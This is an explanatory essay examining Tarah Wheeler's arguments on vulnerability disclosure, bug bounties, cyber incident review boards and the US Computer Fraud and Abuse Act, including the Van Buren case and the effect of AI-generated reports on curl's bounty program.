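# Tarah Wheeler on vulnerability disclosure, security research ethics and protecting good-faith hackers

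## Who Tarah Wheeler is and how security flaws get reported

Tarah Wheeler is an American security executive and policy writer. She argues that companies should welcome reports of security flaws from outsiders and pay for the serious ones. She also argues that the main US anti-hacking law scares off the people most likely to help. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the finder reports a flaw to the company privately, and the two agree on the fix and on when to publish, sometimes through a third party.

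Wheeler has worked on both ends of that exchange. She was a senior director of engineering in Symantec's website security business in 2016 and 2017, and then ran offensive security at Splunk, a data-analysis company, until 2019. Offensive security means attacking your employer's systems, with permission, to find weak points before a stranger does. She also held policy fellowships at the think tank New America (2017 to 2022), Harvard's Belfer Center (2020 to 2022) and the Council on Foreign Relations (2022 to 2025). These dates come from her January 2026 résumé, *Tarah M. Wheeler* (2026). She is now Chief Security Officer of TPO Group, a consulting firm that handles attacks by nation states, and still runs Red Queen Technologies, which she founded in 2012.

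The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, put Wheeler on its advisory board in June 2020 and later on its board of directors, where she chairs the audit committee. Wheeler is herself one of the security researchers she wants the law to protect, and when she joined the board of directors she said that EFF had stood by her and other researchers "when we needed a champion the most".

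### Where her views are on record

Wheeler explains her position most fully in a late 2021 interview on *How to Fix the Internet*, a podcast EFF produces. The hosts are from EFF, the conversation is friendly, and nobody argues the other side, so objections to it have to come from other sources.

In a trade magazine column that year, *Remember GDPR?*, Stamboliyska and Wheeler (2021) told companies to take new guidelines on vulnerabilities as seriously as the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. The guidelines came from the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries. Stamboliyska and Wheeler predicted that regulation would follow, and they were about half right. Sivesind (2026), in *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure*, reports that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software suppliers to maintain a disclosure policy. But the Act came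 through ordinary legislation, while they had expected the new rules to reach companies as international best practice, without passing through governments first.

The OECD paper behind the column, *Encouraging Vulnerability Treatment* (2021), is weaker evidence of what Wheeler thinks because she was only an adviser. OECD staff drafted it, consulting 94 outside experts and thanking 21 of them by name, including Wheeler.

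In July 2022 Wheeler ran a workshop at the OECD that led to a definition of a good-faith researcher, a code of conduct for researchers and best practices for the organisations that receive their reports. The Good Faith Cybersecurity Researchers Coalition, on whose board she sat, announced the definition in its *Community Newsletter, November 2023*. On the project's page, GFCRC, Wheeler invites anyone to propose changes and says the aim is to spare from prosecution "those whose only crime is that of curiosity".

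*See Something, Say Something* (Stevens, Tran and colleagues, 2021), a report on how Canada should handle vulnerability disclosure, is easy to credit to Wheeler by mistake. An older résumé, *Tarah M Wheeler*, which runs to 2022, lists her as a "contributor", but she is not among the eleven contributors listed in the report. Her name appears in Appendix B, with sixteen others who took part in the project's expert workshops in early 2021 and agreed to have their names printed. The workshops ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so although she probably influenced the report, outsiders can't measure how much. The report states that the recommendations are its authors' alone, and her 2026 résumé no longer lists the report.

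It is still one of the clearer guides to the subject, and several of the definitions below come from it.

### Vulnerabilities, policies and good faith

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, hardware or its setup that lets someone do what the system's security rules forbid. The OECD drafters separate flaws in code from flaws in the way an organisation installs and maintains that code. The standard example of the second kind is the breach at Equifax, the US credit bureau, which had not applied an available patch. The breach affected 56% of American adults and cost Equifax at least $1.4 billion. Wheeler counts herself among the victims. The distinction determines who should get the report, since a flaw in code has to go to whoever wrote it, because only they can issue a proper fix, while a badly maintained server should be reported to whoever runs it.

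The OECD drafters call flawless code an unrealistic goal. They cite a security firm whose tool found at least one known vulnerability in every application it scanned, with a median of 15. An organisation can still influence who finds the next vulnerability and whether that person reports it.

An organisation does this mainly through a vulnerability disclosure policy, a public statement of how to report flaws and what testing it permits. The policy usually includes a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow its conditions. GitHub, the code-hosting company, promises in its policy not to pursue good-faith researchers even for accidental violations. A bug bounty goes further and pays outsiders for valid reports. Many organisations have a policy but no bounty, and some offer something in between. Stevens and colleagues found that the Dutch National Cyber Security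 Centre thanked people with anything from a T-shirt to a maximum of €300. They also found that 60 percent of G20 members had a clear process for reporting flaws in government systems, but Canada did not.

"Good faith" is the hardest of these terms to define. Stevens and colleagues use it for disclosure that aims to fix the flaw and causes minimal harm, so a researcher's motive and conduct must both meet the standard. Dutch prosecutors assess it by asking whether the person acted for a substantial social interest, whether they went further than they needed to, and whether they told the right party before anyone else.

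A case from late 2020 shows how much this allows. Victor Gevers, a Dutch researcher, was checking the Twitter accounts of prominent US election candidates and found that Donald Trump's password was "MAGA2020!". Gevers changed no settings, posted nothing, tried to warn the campaign and then went to the press. The prosecutor concluded that he had acted as an ethical researcher and was exempt. Gevers had no permission to test the account, so he would have had a much weaker defense under a rule that depends on the owner's permission, which is roughly how US disclosure policies work.

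### One report from start to finish

In the EFF interview, Wheeler gives the example of a cross-site scripting flaw in a company's website. Suppose the site has a search box, and the results page repeats whatever the visitor typed. If the site doesn't neutralise that text first, a visitor can type code instead of a query, and the browser will run it as if the company had written it. An attacker would send a customer a link with such code hidden in it. If the customer is logged in when they click the link, the code may be able to read their details or act in their name.

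A careful finder stops well short of that. To prove the flaw exists, she types a harmless snippet that makes her own browser show a pop-up, then writes down the steps so that someone else can repeat them. The Guardian Project's *Researcher Disclosure Policy* is a useful model because it sets rules for the finders rather than the company. Its researchers promise to confirm that a flaw is real and reproducible, and to touch no more user data than that requires.

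After finding a flaw, a researcher needs someone to report it to. Wheeler says the industry's usual first step is to email security@ followed by the company's domain, an address researchers expect to work. If it doesn't, they search the site for technical support or a security team. Many sites now also publish a security.txt file, a short text file in a fixed location that lists the right contact, and the Guardian Project recommends looking there first.

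Wheeler's most practical advice on this step is that people inside companies should send a message to their own security@ address and find out where it goes. It may bounce or go to someone who has left the company, and in one case she found that it went to the CEO's chief of staff. The test takes a minute and catches a failure that makes every later step impossible, but it doesn't show whether anyone who receives a report can act on it. In July 2026, five cybersecurity organisations from the US, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, most of them government agencies, went further with joint guidance. As Sivesind summarises it, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, 2026) calls for a dedicated intake team, separate from customer support, so that reports neither leak nor get lost.

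The next step is the private report, which Wheeler warns must not start off sounding like a ransom demand. GitHub sensibly advises reporters to state their terms for publication early and not to expect money from a company with no public bounty. But Wheeler's warning is harder to follow than it seems, because a stranger's email that describes a security flaw in your website, mentions a date and asks about a reward looks a lot like extortion, whatever the sender meant.

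Wheeler says that much of the time, researchers who report flaws "just get ignored." She opened the interview with a story about being in the same position. Walking down the street one night in 2010, she saw the front door of a bridal shop hanging open. She put her head in and called out, but got no answer. She locked the door from the inside, pulled it shut, and left a note saying that something might be wrong with the lock. The shop never replied.

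The story illustrates the silence well, but it makes the rest look a little too easy. Wheeler could fix the shop's problem herself by shutting the door, while someone who finds a website flaw can only ask the owner to fix it. She also reached inside a shop that wasn't hers. Most people would forgive that on a dark street, but doing the equivalent to a computer worries lawyers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, or CFAA, is the main US federal anti-hacking law. It applies to anyone who accesses a computer "without authorization" or exceeds the access they have, and it carries both criminal penalties and a right to sue. *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research*, a guide on the site disclose.io, describes the line between authorized and unauthorized conduct as "sometimes nebulous". Wheeler's case against the law starts from the fear this uncertainty causes.

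If the company does respond, its staff triage the report by checking that the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is. The joint guidance sets a target of two to three business days for acknowledging a report. Wheeler, who has done triage on the company side, says companies that can't fix a flaw quickly may prefer not to acknowledge it, partly on their lawyers' advice.

The fix for the search box is small. The site has to treat what visitors type as text, never as code. Because the company runs the website, every visitor gets the repaired version as soon as it goes live. With software that customers install, the company can only offer a patch and hope that people apply it, which Equifax failed to do before its breach. Either way, the organisations behind the joint guidance advise sending the fix back to the finder, who knows best how to check whether the hole has closed.

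In the final step, the company publishes a description of the flaw, credits the finder and, in most cases, registers the flaw under a CVE identifier, a number in a shared public catalogue. The five organisations object to blanket non-disclosure agreements and to silent fixes, which leave customers unaware that they were exposed.

The two sides are most likely to disagree over timing. In March 2008 researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands told the chipmaker NXP that they had broken the encryption on its MIFARE Classic chip, which transit systems in London, Hong Kong and Boston used. With a cloned card they could ride for free or enter government buildings. They planned to publish in October, and the Dutch intelligence service thought the delay reasonable. Although the researchers had done everything CVD requires of a finder, NXP went to court in June to stop them, and lost. The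 judge held that the danger came from the chip's design, not from the people describing it. Stevens and colleagues credit the case with shaping Dutch policy on disclosure ever since.

### What else a finder can do

CVD is voluntary. The finder of the search-box flaw could instead publish everything at once, usually with working demonstration code, which is called full disclosure. Researchers have done this for decades to shame slow companies into acting. It does put pressure on companies, but it also shows attackers how to exploit the flaw before a fix exists. CVD keeps some of that pressure by letting the finder go public later if necessary, since a company could otherwise stall forever without consequence. GitHub considers it acceptable to go public after a period of time if the maintainers never answer or ask for too long a wait.

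A researcher who finds a flaw can also sell it. Criminals buy flaws on illicit markets, and governments buy them on what people in the field call the grey market. The OECD notes that police and intelligence agencies use such purchases for offensive operations. Both kinds of buyer want the flaw to stay open, so no one tells the company, and its customers remain exposed for as long as the flaw stays secret.

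Or she can tell no one. That is the easiest choice for a finder who expects to be ignored or fears a lawsuit, but it leaves the search box vulnerable to whoever tries it next.

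## Wheeler's case for rewarding people who report flaws

Wheeler thinks companies ignore reports because they and the finders want different things. In the EFF interview, she says researchers operate on gratitude and money, while corporations operate on liability and brand management. A short email saying "thanks, we're looking into it" is a courtesy to the finder, but the company's lawyers see it as evidence, because it proves the company knew about the flaw on a particular date and suggests a promise to fix it in a timely manner. Wheeler adds that researchers and in-house lawyers have very different ideas of what "timely" means. If the engineers can't fix the flaw soon, the lawyers may well be right that silence is safer for the company. But silence leaves customers exposed and gives the finder less reason to report the next flaw.

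Wheeler's remedy is to reward people more for reporting flaws. She thinks anyone who tries to help should at least be thanked. In her view, someone who reports a flaw that could take down the whole company should get serious money, while someone who reports a small one shouldn't expect a large reward. She doesn't give specific amounts or say who should judge how serious a flaw is.

Wheeler's main example doesn't support rewards very well. When the hosts asked what happens to ordinary people if a company ignores a researcher's report, she cited Equifax, which she said "decided" not to patch its servers. The patch already existed, so a bigger reward for the finder would have changed nothing, whether or not Equifax chose deliberately. Equifax does illustrate another of her points, that behind every breach people either didn't know about a flaw or knew and put off fixing it.

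### Putting a price on a flaw

The open-source project curl ran the kind of scheme Wheeler describes. curl is a free tool for transferring data that runs inside phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *curl bug-bounty stats* that the typical reward was $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one. By then curl had paid out $84,260 for 69 flaws, or about $1,220 each, which is very cheap for software on billions of devices. Of the 477 reports it had received, 15.4 percent described real vulnerabilities.

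Katie Moussouris, who started Microsoft's first bug bounty and led the launch of the Pentagon's, is more skeptical of bounties. In the abstract of a conference talk, *Bug Bounty Evolution* (2022), she wrote that they were "growing stale". She argued that they had brought neither the security nor the livelihoods that supporters like her had hoped for, and that hackers were being treated as disposable workers. She also asked whether bounties had ever been able to compete on price with the people who buy flaws for attacks.

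That last doubt weakens Cindy Cohn's version of the argument more than Wheeler's. Cohn, the EFF lawyer who co-hosted the interview, worried about a researcher selling a flaw to someone who wants to undermine an election, and said society shouldn't have to depend on the researcher's goodwill. But a $5,000 reward is unlikely to win over a person who is willing to sell to attackers. A few companies can offer much more. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* gives a top reward of $1.5 million for one especially difficult attack on the security chip in Google's Pixel phones. Most organisations will never come close to that. But a modest bounty can persuade an honest person to spend her evenings examining an organisation's code and write up what she finds, which is all Wheeler's case requires.

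A company can also use a bounty as a substitute for careful development. It releases a product quickly, waits for outsiders to find the security flaws and pays only for the ones they report. Wheeler doesn't want this either. In the same interview she complained that too few companies review their products for security early in development, because reviews are expensive and qualified reviewers are scarce. But a bounty is cheaper than a review, and her proposal doesn't stop a company from offering bounties and skipping the reviews.

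### Learning from accidents as pilots do

A bounty can get a flaw reported, but it doesn't help other companies learn from a breach. Wheeler looks to aviation for a way to do that. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, determines the probable cause and recommends changes. Wheeler says that pilots constantly tell each other what they did wrong and nobody punishes them for it, while people in security hide their mistakes in emails marked as confidential between attorney and client.

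*Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021) sets out what a "Cyber NTSB" would need. The report came out of a four-month online workshop that Harvard's Belfer Center organised for more than 70 experts. Rob Knake and Adam Shostack led the project and Wheeler joined to help draft the report, so it is less purely her view than the interview is. The three were also less optimistic about voluntary openness than Wheeler was in the interview. They wrote that companies disclose the minimum the law demands and control the story when they say more. An investigating board would therefore probably need subpoena power, the legal authority to demand documents and testimony.

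They wanted investigations to be "blameless", but they still wanted investigators to say plainly which security products and tools had failed. They also wanted fact-finding kept separate from fault-finding, so that a company could tell investigators what happened without helping its opponents sue. Courts and regulators would still hold companies to account for poor security, though Knake and colleagues admitted that this balance would be hard to strike.

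Wheeler and her co-authors thought it would be easier to start with near misses, in which at least one defense stopped the attack, because a company has less to hide when little went wrong. Aviation's near-miss system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and its staff quickly remove anything that identifies the people involved.

The comparison with aviation has limits. A company can often hide a breach, which an airline can't do with a plane crash. Attackers will also study whatever a board publishes, which is of little concern when investigating engine failures. Knake and colleagues accepted this and still favoured publishing as widely as possible while withholding the most sensitive parts.

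Cohn objected that openness must not end accountability. When a plane crashes, she said, we still expect the company to answer for the damage. Wheeler, by contrast, had been worried that lawsuits over ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment, would lead hospitals to say less, pay more ransoms and turn patients away. In her example, a patient sued a hospital after her daughter died, saying it had not given proper care during an attack.

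The example is less certain than she made it sound. Wheeler told it from memory, and the headline of the newspaper story EFF links to describes an "alleged" ransomware death. The lesson she drew is doubtful too. By her own account, people sue hospitals partly for concealing attacks, and a hospital can avoid that complaint by telling patients sooner. Cohn's alternative seems better. She said that under California's breach notification law, a company that tells people promptly reduces its legal risk but doesn't eliminate it. Knake and colleagues suggested that Congress consider a similar bargain, with liability protection in exchange for candour.

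In 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was loosely modelled on the NTSB and brought together government and private experts to review major incidents. Because the order gave the board no power to compel companies, Knake and colleagues advised it to start with the failures of federal agencies, which the White House could force to cooperate. They asked Congress to give any such board its own legal powers, sector by sector, and to keep regulators from running the investigations, since a regulator's own mistakes might have contributed to the incident.

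In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory boards, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). The department's memo, quoted in SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*, included the phrase "eliminating the misuse of resources". The dismissals halted the board's inquiry into Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that had broken into American telecom companies, according to SC Media's *Trump's disbanding of Cyber Safety Review Board draws ire*. In May, a group of senators asked the department to re-establish the board (Senator Warner's office, 2025). In September, Greene's *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025) described its future as still undecided.

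The board's fate is weak evidence about whether blameless investigation works, because the board never had the powers Knake and colleagues thought it needed. It does support their advice about Congress, because Congress gave the NTSB its job, while the next administration was able to dismiss this board's members with a memo.

### What AI did to the reports

In 2021 it was reasonable to treat a stranger's report as scarce and probably worth reading. By mid-2025 that was no longer true at curl. Only about 5 percent of that year's reports were genuine vulnerabilities, and checking a report took three or four people 30 minutes to three hours each, according to CoClaw, a site that summarised Stenberg's posts. That works out at 30 to 240 hours of work per real flaw, compared with roughly 10 to 80 hours at the old rate of 15 percent. Sorting the reports probably cost more than the average bounty,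 even before any bounty was paid.

Paying by severity made the problem worse. Someone with a chatbot could produce a plausible report in minutes and had nothing to lose by calling the flaw critical. In a 2026 conference talk covered by LWN, a Linux news site, Stenberg said the dream of a big payout was "why every report is labeled critical." He had tried making people declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He had also tried bans, but a banned user could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. curl ended its bounty at the end of January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

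The reports kept coming, and they got better. Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the share of real vulnerabilities was back to its old level, even though almost every report now involved AI.

| Period at curl | Bounty? | Volume of reports | Share that were real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 477 reports, from 2019 | Yes | About 6 a month | 15.4% |
| First half of 2025 | Yes | More than double earlier years | About 5% |
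| March and April 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

The money surely attracted some of the junk, but the AI tools also improved over the same months. When Stenberg asked around, people from more than two dozen other projects said they were seeing the same trend. One was Firefox, whose developer was paying bounties long before Google did, so the end of curl's bounty can't be the whole explanation.

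Google's experience points the other way. On October 1, 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that Google said the "vast majority" of a surge in automated submissions were invalid. So a paying programme was overwhelmed by invalid reports months after the people running an unpaid one had stopped complaining about them. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, found it ironic that Google had spent much of the year praising AI for this kind of work.

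On this evidence, Wheeler's case for thanking people who report flaws has held up better than her case for paying them. In October 2026 curl brought a release forward because of one report of a serious flaw. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, rated it HIGH, a grade curl had given only twice since 2021. The project was offering no bounty, so curl's money wasn't the finder's reason for reporting it, though the finder may have had an employer or a reputation to build.

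### When fixing costs more than finding

Good reports caused a different problem because there were so many of them. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that curl was getting more than one a day in May 2026, four to five times the 2024 rate. The team has to triage every report, and each real flaw then needs a patch and a public advisory. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on this work, and his wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time. Curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July, which he called possibly their best decision in a long while.

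The Internet Bug Bounty, a pooled fund that had paid for curl's rewards, ran into the same imbalance. It paid out only after a project had fixed the flaw, and 80 percent of each reward went to the finder and 20 percent to the project that did the repair. HackerOne (2026), the company that runs the fund, paused new submissions on March 27 because AI-assisted discovery had outgrown the capacity to fix flaws. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, then had to pause its own bounty, as its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains.

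The US government has tried to help with coordination through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House (2026) announced on July 14, 2026. It takes in vulnerability reports from across industries, reduces duplicate scanning and tells defenders what to fix first. The Treasury, Homeland Security and the Department of War run it with companies that take part voluntarily. The White House said that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in vulnerabilities but didn't say how many it had received or how many had been fixed, so the program is hard to judge.

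Project Glasswing gives selected organisations early access to a powerful model so they can secure their software. In the first month, Anthropic and its partners in the project found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can't Afford To Botch* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. The brief also warns that companies will hesitate to share what they find with Gold Eagle if doing so exposes them to liability, and it calls for legal protection. Wheeler makes the same complaint about company lawyers, though here the other party is the government.

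Paying people to report flaws probably no longer adds much security when an AI tool can find those flaws in an afternoon, because the software's owner can run the tool too. AI scans led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, with no payments to outside reporters. Someone still has to check the output. When a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, Stenberg and his colleagues spent hours on them and accepted one, of low severity.

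Pay makes more sense for flaws that are still hard to find, and for repairs. In 2026 Google shifted its Android rewards towards flaws that AI tools struggle to find, and it now gives extra consideration to reports that include a suggested fix, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*. While its open-source bounty is frozen, Google is sending researchers to its other programmes, including one that pays for security improvements to its open-source code. It paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026. Wheeler's scale could fairly easily be extended to reward difficulty and help with the repair as well as severity.

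Her scale doesn't settle who pays when the software is free. A company that sells a product has a reason to fund repairs because it could lose customers. Most of curl's users pay nothing, including large companies that build it into their products. Google, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and OpenAI have put up $12.5 million for tools to help open-source maintainers sort through reports, according to daily.dev's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, but somebody still has to write the patches. Before the July break, Stenberg promised that paying customers would keep their support throughout. He thought this might persuade worried companies to sign up, but none did.

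## Wheeler's case against the US anti-hacking law

Rewards do little for researchers who expect to be sued, and Wheeler blames the CFAA for that fear. "We don't need the CFAA," she says in the EFF interview. She argues that fraud and theft were already crimes, and that committing them on a computer changes only the medium. She says the law terrifies curious people who want to obey it, while dishonest people only have to evade federal agents long enough to make a quick profit. She also blames it for a shortage of senior security experts.

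### What the law forbids

Congress passed a narrow computer-crime law in 1984 and widened it two years later. Cohn joked in the interview that nobody should base a law on a Matthew Broderick film, referring to *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager nearly starts a nuclear war by getting into a military computer. A House report did cite the film, according to *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), though lawmakers had been interested in computer crime since at least the 1970s.

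The modern law covers seven kinds of conduct, from taking national security secrets to trafficking in passwords. Its broadest provision makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Shooting the Messenger*, explains that prosecutors have to prove little else. Any device that can connect to the internet qualifies, viewing information counts as obtaining it, and nobody has to have been harmed. Authorization is therefore the main limit on the law.

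Authorization is hard to define. Suppose the web address of a customer's invoice at an online shop ends in 1041. She changes the number to 1042 and sees a stranger's invoice. No password stopped her, so in one sense the site let her in, but the company never meant her to see that page. She could confirm the flaw only by trying it, which meant obtaining information. The Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, the section of its manual that guides prosecutors on the CFAA, is fairly strict on this point. A security barrier can count even if it fails, and a user who may open only her own account can face charges for opening someone else's.

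Private parties can sue under the CFAA too. Most plaintiffs qualify by showing a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which can include the reasonable cost of responding to the offense, assessing the damage and restoring the system. Staff time counts, so Pfefferkorn considers the $5,000 threshold easy to meet. Courts disagree about what else counts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepts only harm from the intrusion itself, while the Fourth Circuit, which includes Virginia and Maryland, reads the definition broadly. A company still has to prove a violation to win, but it can sue without a prosecutor's agreement, and it can threaten to sue just by sending a letter.

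### Van Buren and the license plate

Before 2021, federal courts disagreed about whether people who had permission to use a computer committed a crime by using it for a forbidden purpose. Several appeals courts held that they did. Under that reading of the law, a website's owner could in theory make research a federal offense by forbidding it in the terms of service. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States*, a few months before Wheeler's interview.

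Wheeler describes Nathan Van Buren as a police officer who "collaborated with criminals to harass women" and looked the women up on his work computer. The appeals court's 2019 opinion, FindLaw's *United States v. Van Buren*, gives a different account. Van Buren, a police sergeant in Cumming, Georgia, was short of money and asked a local man, Andrew Albo, for about $15,000, pretending it was for his son's medical bills. Albo recorded him and went to the sheriff's office, and the FBI set up a sting. Albo gave Van Buren a total of $6,000 and asked him to find out whether a woman from a strip club was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran one license plate through a police database, but the FBI had made up both the plate number and the woman. At least one real woman had accused Albo of harassing her, which may be where Wheeler's version comes from, but prosecutors never charged Van Buren with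 harassing anyone.

They charged him with computer fraud and with honest-services fraud, which here meant cheating the public of his honest service by taking a bribe. A jury convicted him of both in October 2017, and he received an 18-month prison sentence, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Cop Presses 11th Circuit to Overturn Bribery Conviction*.

The Supreme Court overturned the computer-fraud conviction by six votes to three, in a dispute over the meaning of the word "so". Under the CFAA, a person exceeds authorized access by using a computer to get information he is not "entitled so to obtain". The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that the government took "so" to cover the circumstances of the search, including the department's rule that officers could use the database only for police work. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority,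 thought it referred only to the method just mentioned in the statute, using a computer. On her reading, an employee who may open Folder Y but not Folder X breaks this law by opening Folder X, but not by opening Folder Y for a bad reason. Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down" test.

She also thought the government's reading would turn "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens" into criminals. Mann's *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* gives her example of people who use a pseudonym on Facebook. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, compared the case to trespass, which a person can commit by entering land with permission and then using it for something else. Most people would probably agree with Thomas that Van Buren had no right to that record, but the trespass comparison suits a police database better than a public website, where the owner can write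 any rule he likes and few visitors read it.

The ruling helped researchers a good deal, but in a footnote the Court declined to decide whether a "gate" has to be technical, such as a password, or can be a written rule. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employee who plays solitaire although company policy bans all access to the games folder. He might be breaking the law even though no password protects the folder. Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work Barrett cited five times, had urged the Court to settle the point. He said in ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* that the ruling "answers a lot", though not everything. Voatz, a mobile voting company, soon used this uncertainty. It told researchers that they could still face prosecution "even if your purpose is noble", according to Pfefferkorn's Brookings essay *America’s anti-hacking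 laws pose a risk to national security*.

Barrett's reading also keeps a distinction between paper and electronic files that Wheeler finds absurd. Wheeler says Van Buren's crime would have been the same if he had looked in a filing cabinet. In one of Barrett's examples, someone is allowed to read the paper copies of certain files but not the electronic ones. He commits no crime under the CFAA if he reads them from the cabinet, but he does if he opens the same files on a computer.

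Wheeler says companies mostly use the CFAA to stop departing employees from starting rival businesses, though she gives no figures. Her claim is probably out of date, because after *Van Buren* an employee who copies records he was allowed to open no longer violates the law, whatever he plans to do with them.

### Whether other laws are enough

Wheeler says prosecutors already had names for what Van Buren did, including fraud. The bribery charge is a good test of that claim. In 2019 the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Georgia, overturned the bribery conviction because the trial judge hadn't told the jury that a bribed official has to act on something comparable to a lawsuit or a hearing. Telling a civilian whether a woman was an undercover officer didn't qualify by itself. The court ordered a new trial and suggested that prosecutors might have a stronger case if they argued that Van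 Buren had been ready to compromise an investigation into prostitution at the club.

After the Supreme Court's decision, the Eleventh Circuit sent the case back to the trial court in *United States v. Van Buren* (2021). That ruling doesn't mention the bribery charge, and it is unclear whether prosecutors retried him. If they didn't, an officer who had confessed to running the search for money escaped conviction under both laws.

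The court thought the evidence could support a bribery conviction on a better theory, so this doesn't refute Wheeler. But it shows that even when a crime has a name, the law may not fit the conduct. The Congressional Research Service makes a similar point about employees who sell records they are allowed to see. Laws on trade secrets, espionage, health privacy or wire fraud will cover many of these cases, but probably not all.

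Some harmful conduct involves neither fraud nor theft. In late 1988 a graduate student's research into weak network security went wrong and disrupted computers around the country, leading to one of the first CFAA prosecutions, though he wasn't trying to steal anything. In 2022 federal authorities arrested two men from Queens, alleging that they had worked with Russian hackers to break into the taxi dispatch system at Kennedy Airport, then charged drivers to skip the queue. The drivers got what they paid for, so "theft" doesn't describe the scheme well. The clear wrong in both cases was interference with other people's computers, which the CFAA addresses directly.

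Berris describes the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) as a primary federal tool against hacking and ransomware, and reports that the FBI received 800,944 cybercrime complaints in 2022, with potential losses above $10.3 billion. That total includes scams that ordinary fraud law covers, so it overstates the need for a special statute. The law's history is a better reason to keep it strong, because the 1984 version was narrow and the Justice Department complained that it made prosecutions difficult.

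Pfefferkorn replies in her Brookings essay that malicious hackers, especially those overseas, seem undeterred by the threat of prosecution. She may be right about deterrence, but the police still need a law under which to charge the hackers they catch. Wheeler's argument is a better reason to narrow the CFAA than to repeal it.

### What researchers are afraid of

Her claim about fear has much better support. In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) summarise their study of computer science researchers in the United States and Britain. They heard from dozens of researchers, and from lawyers and other professionals who had together helped thousands. Some researchers had abandoned projects or avoided whole areas of work. Others had found flaws and kept them secret, which Pisaniello and colleagues call stockpiling. A stranger offered one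 of them a large sum for the stockpile and their silence. The researcher said they refused, but admitted they had considered it. One participant had spent many months in jail.

The study is qualitative, so it can show what legal fear does to people but not how common it is. Simpson (2026), in *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure*, reports figures from an older survey by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency. Sixty percent of the researchers surveyed cited legal threats as a reason they might not work with a vendor. Fear clearly affects researchers, but 92 percent of those surveyed had still taken part in some form of coordinated disclosure.

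Participants in Pisaniello and colleagues' study named contract law as a worry far more often than any anti-hacking law, because research often breaks a system's terms of service. The CFAA came second, so repealing it would leave the most common worry in place, which is awkward for Wheeler's argument. They also named fraud, because researchers sometimes have to create fake accounts to test a system, and fraud law is part of what Wheeler would rely on instead of the CFAA.

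*Research Threats*, disclose.io's archive of legal threats against good-faith researchers, listed 75 confirmed incidents as of July 6, 2026. These come from many countries and involve many kinds of law, including copyright, so the total isn't a count of CFAA cases. In 2024 the city of Columbus, Ohio, sued a researcher who had told a local news station how much data a ransomware gang had stolen from the city. The archive lists four claims in that suit, including invasion of privacy and negligence, but none under the CFAA. Four students reported flaws in a timetabling app called FreeHour, gave the company 90 days and asked about a bounty. The company's lawyers advised it to tell the police, who searched three of the students' homes and strip-searched them.

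Nobody can calculate a rate from the 75 incidents without knowing how many reports caused no trouble. The archive also has no entries between July 2024 and May 2026, possibly because companies became more tolerant or because people stopped sending in cases.

The evidence is weakest for Wheeler's claim that the CFAA caused the shortage of senior experts. Pisaniello and colleagues heard from researchers about people leaving the field, so the law has probably driven some talent away. But the estimates Pfefferkorn cites, of roughly 350,000 to almost 500,000 unfilled US security jobs in 2021, cover every level of seniority. The worldwide shortfall was over three million, which is hard to blame on one American statute, even if other countries have copied it. Wheeler also gives other reasons in the interview, including companies that don't welcome security reviewers and a lack of diversity at the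 top.

### Narrower remedies

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access the computer only for "good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction" of flaws, work "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public", and use what they learn "primarily to promote the security or safety" of that type of product or service, or of its users. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner doesn't qualify.

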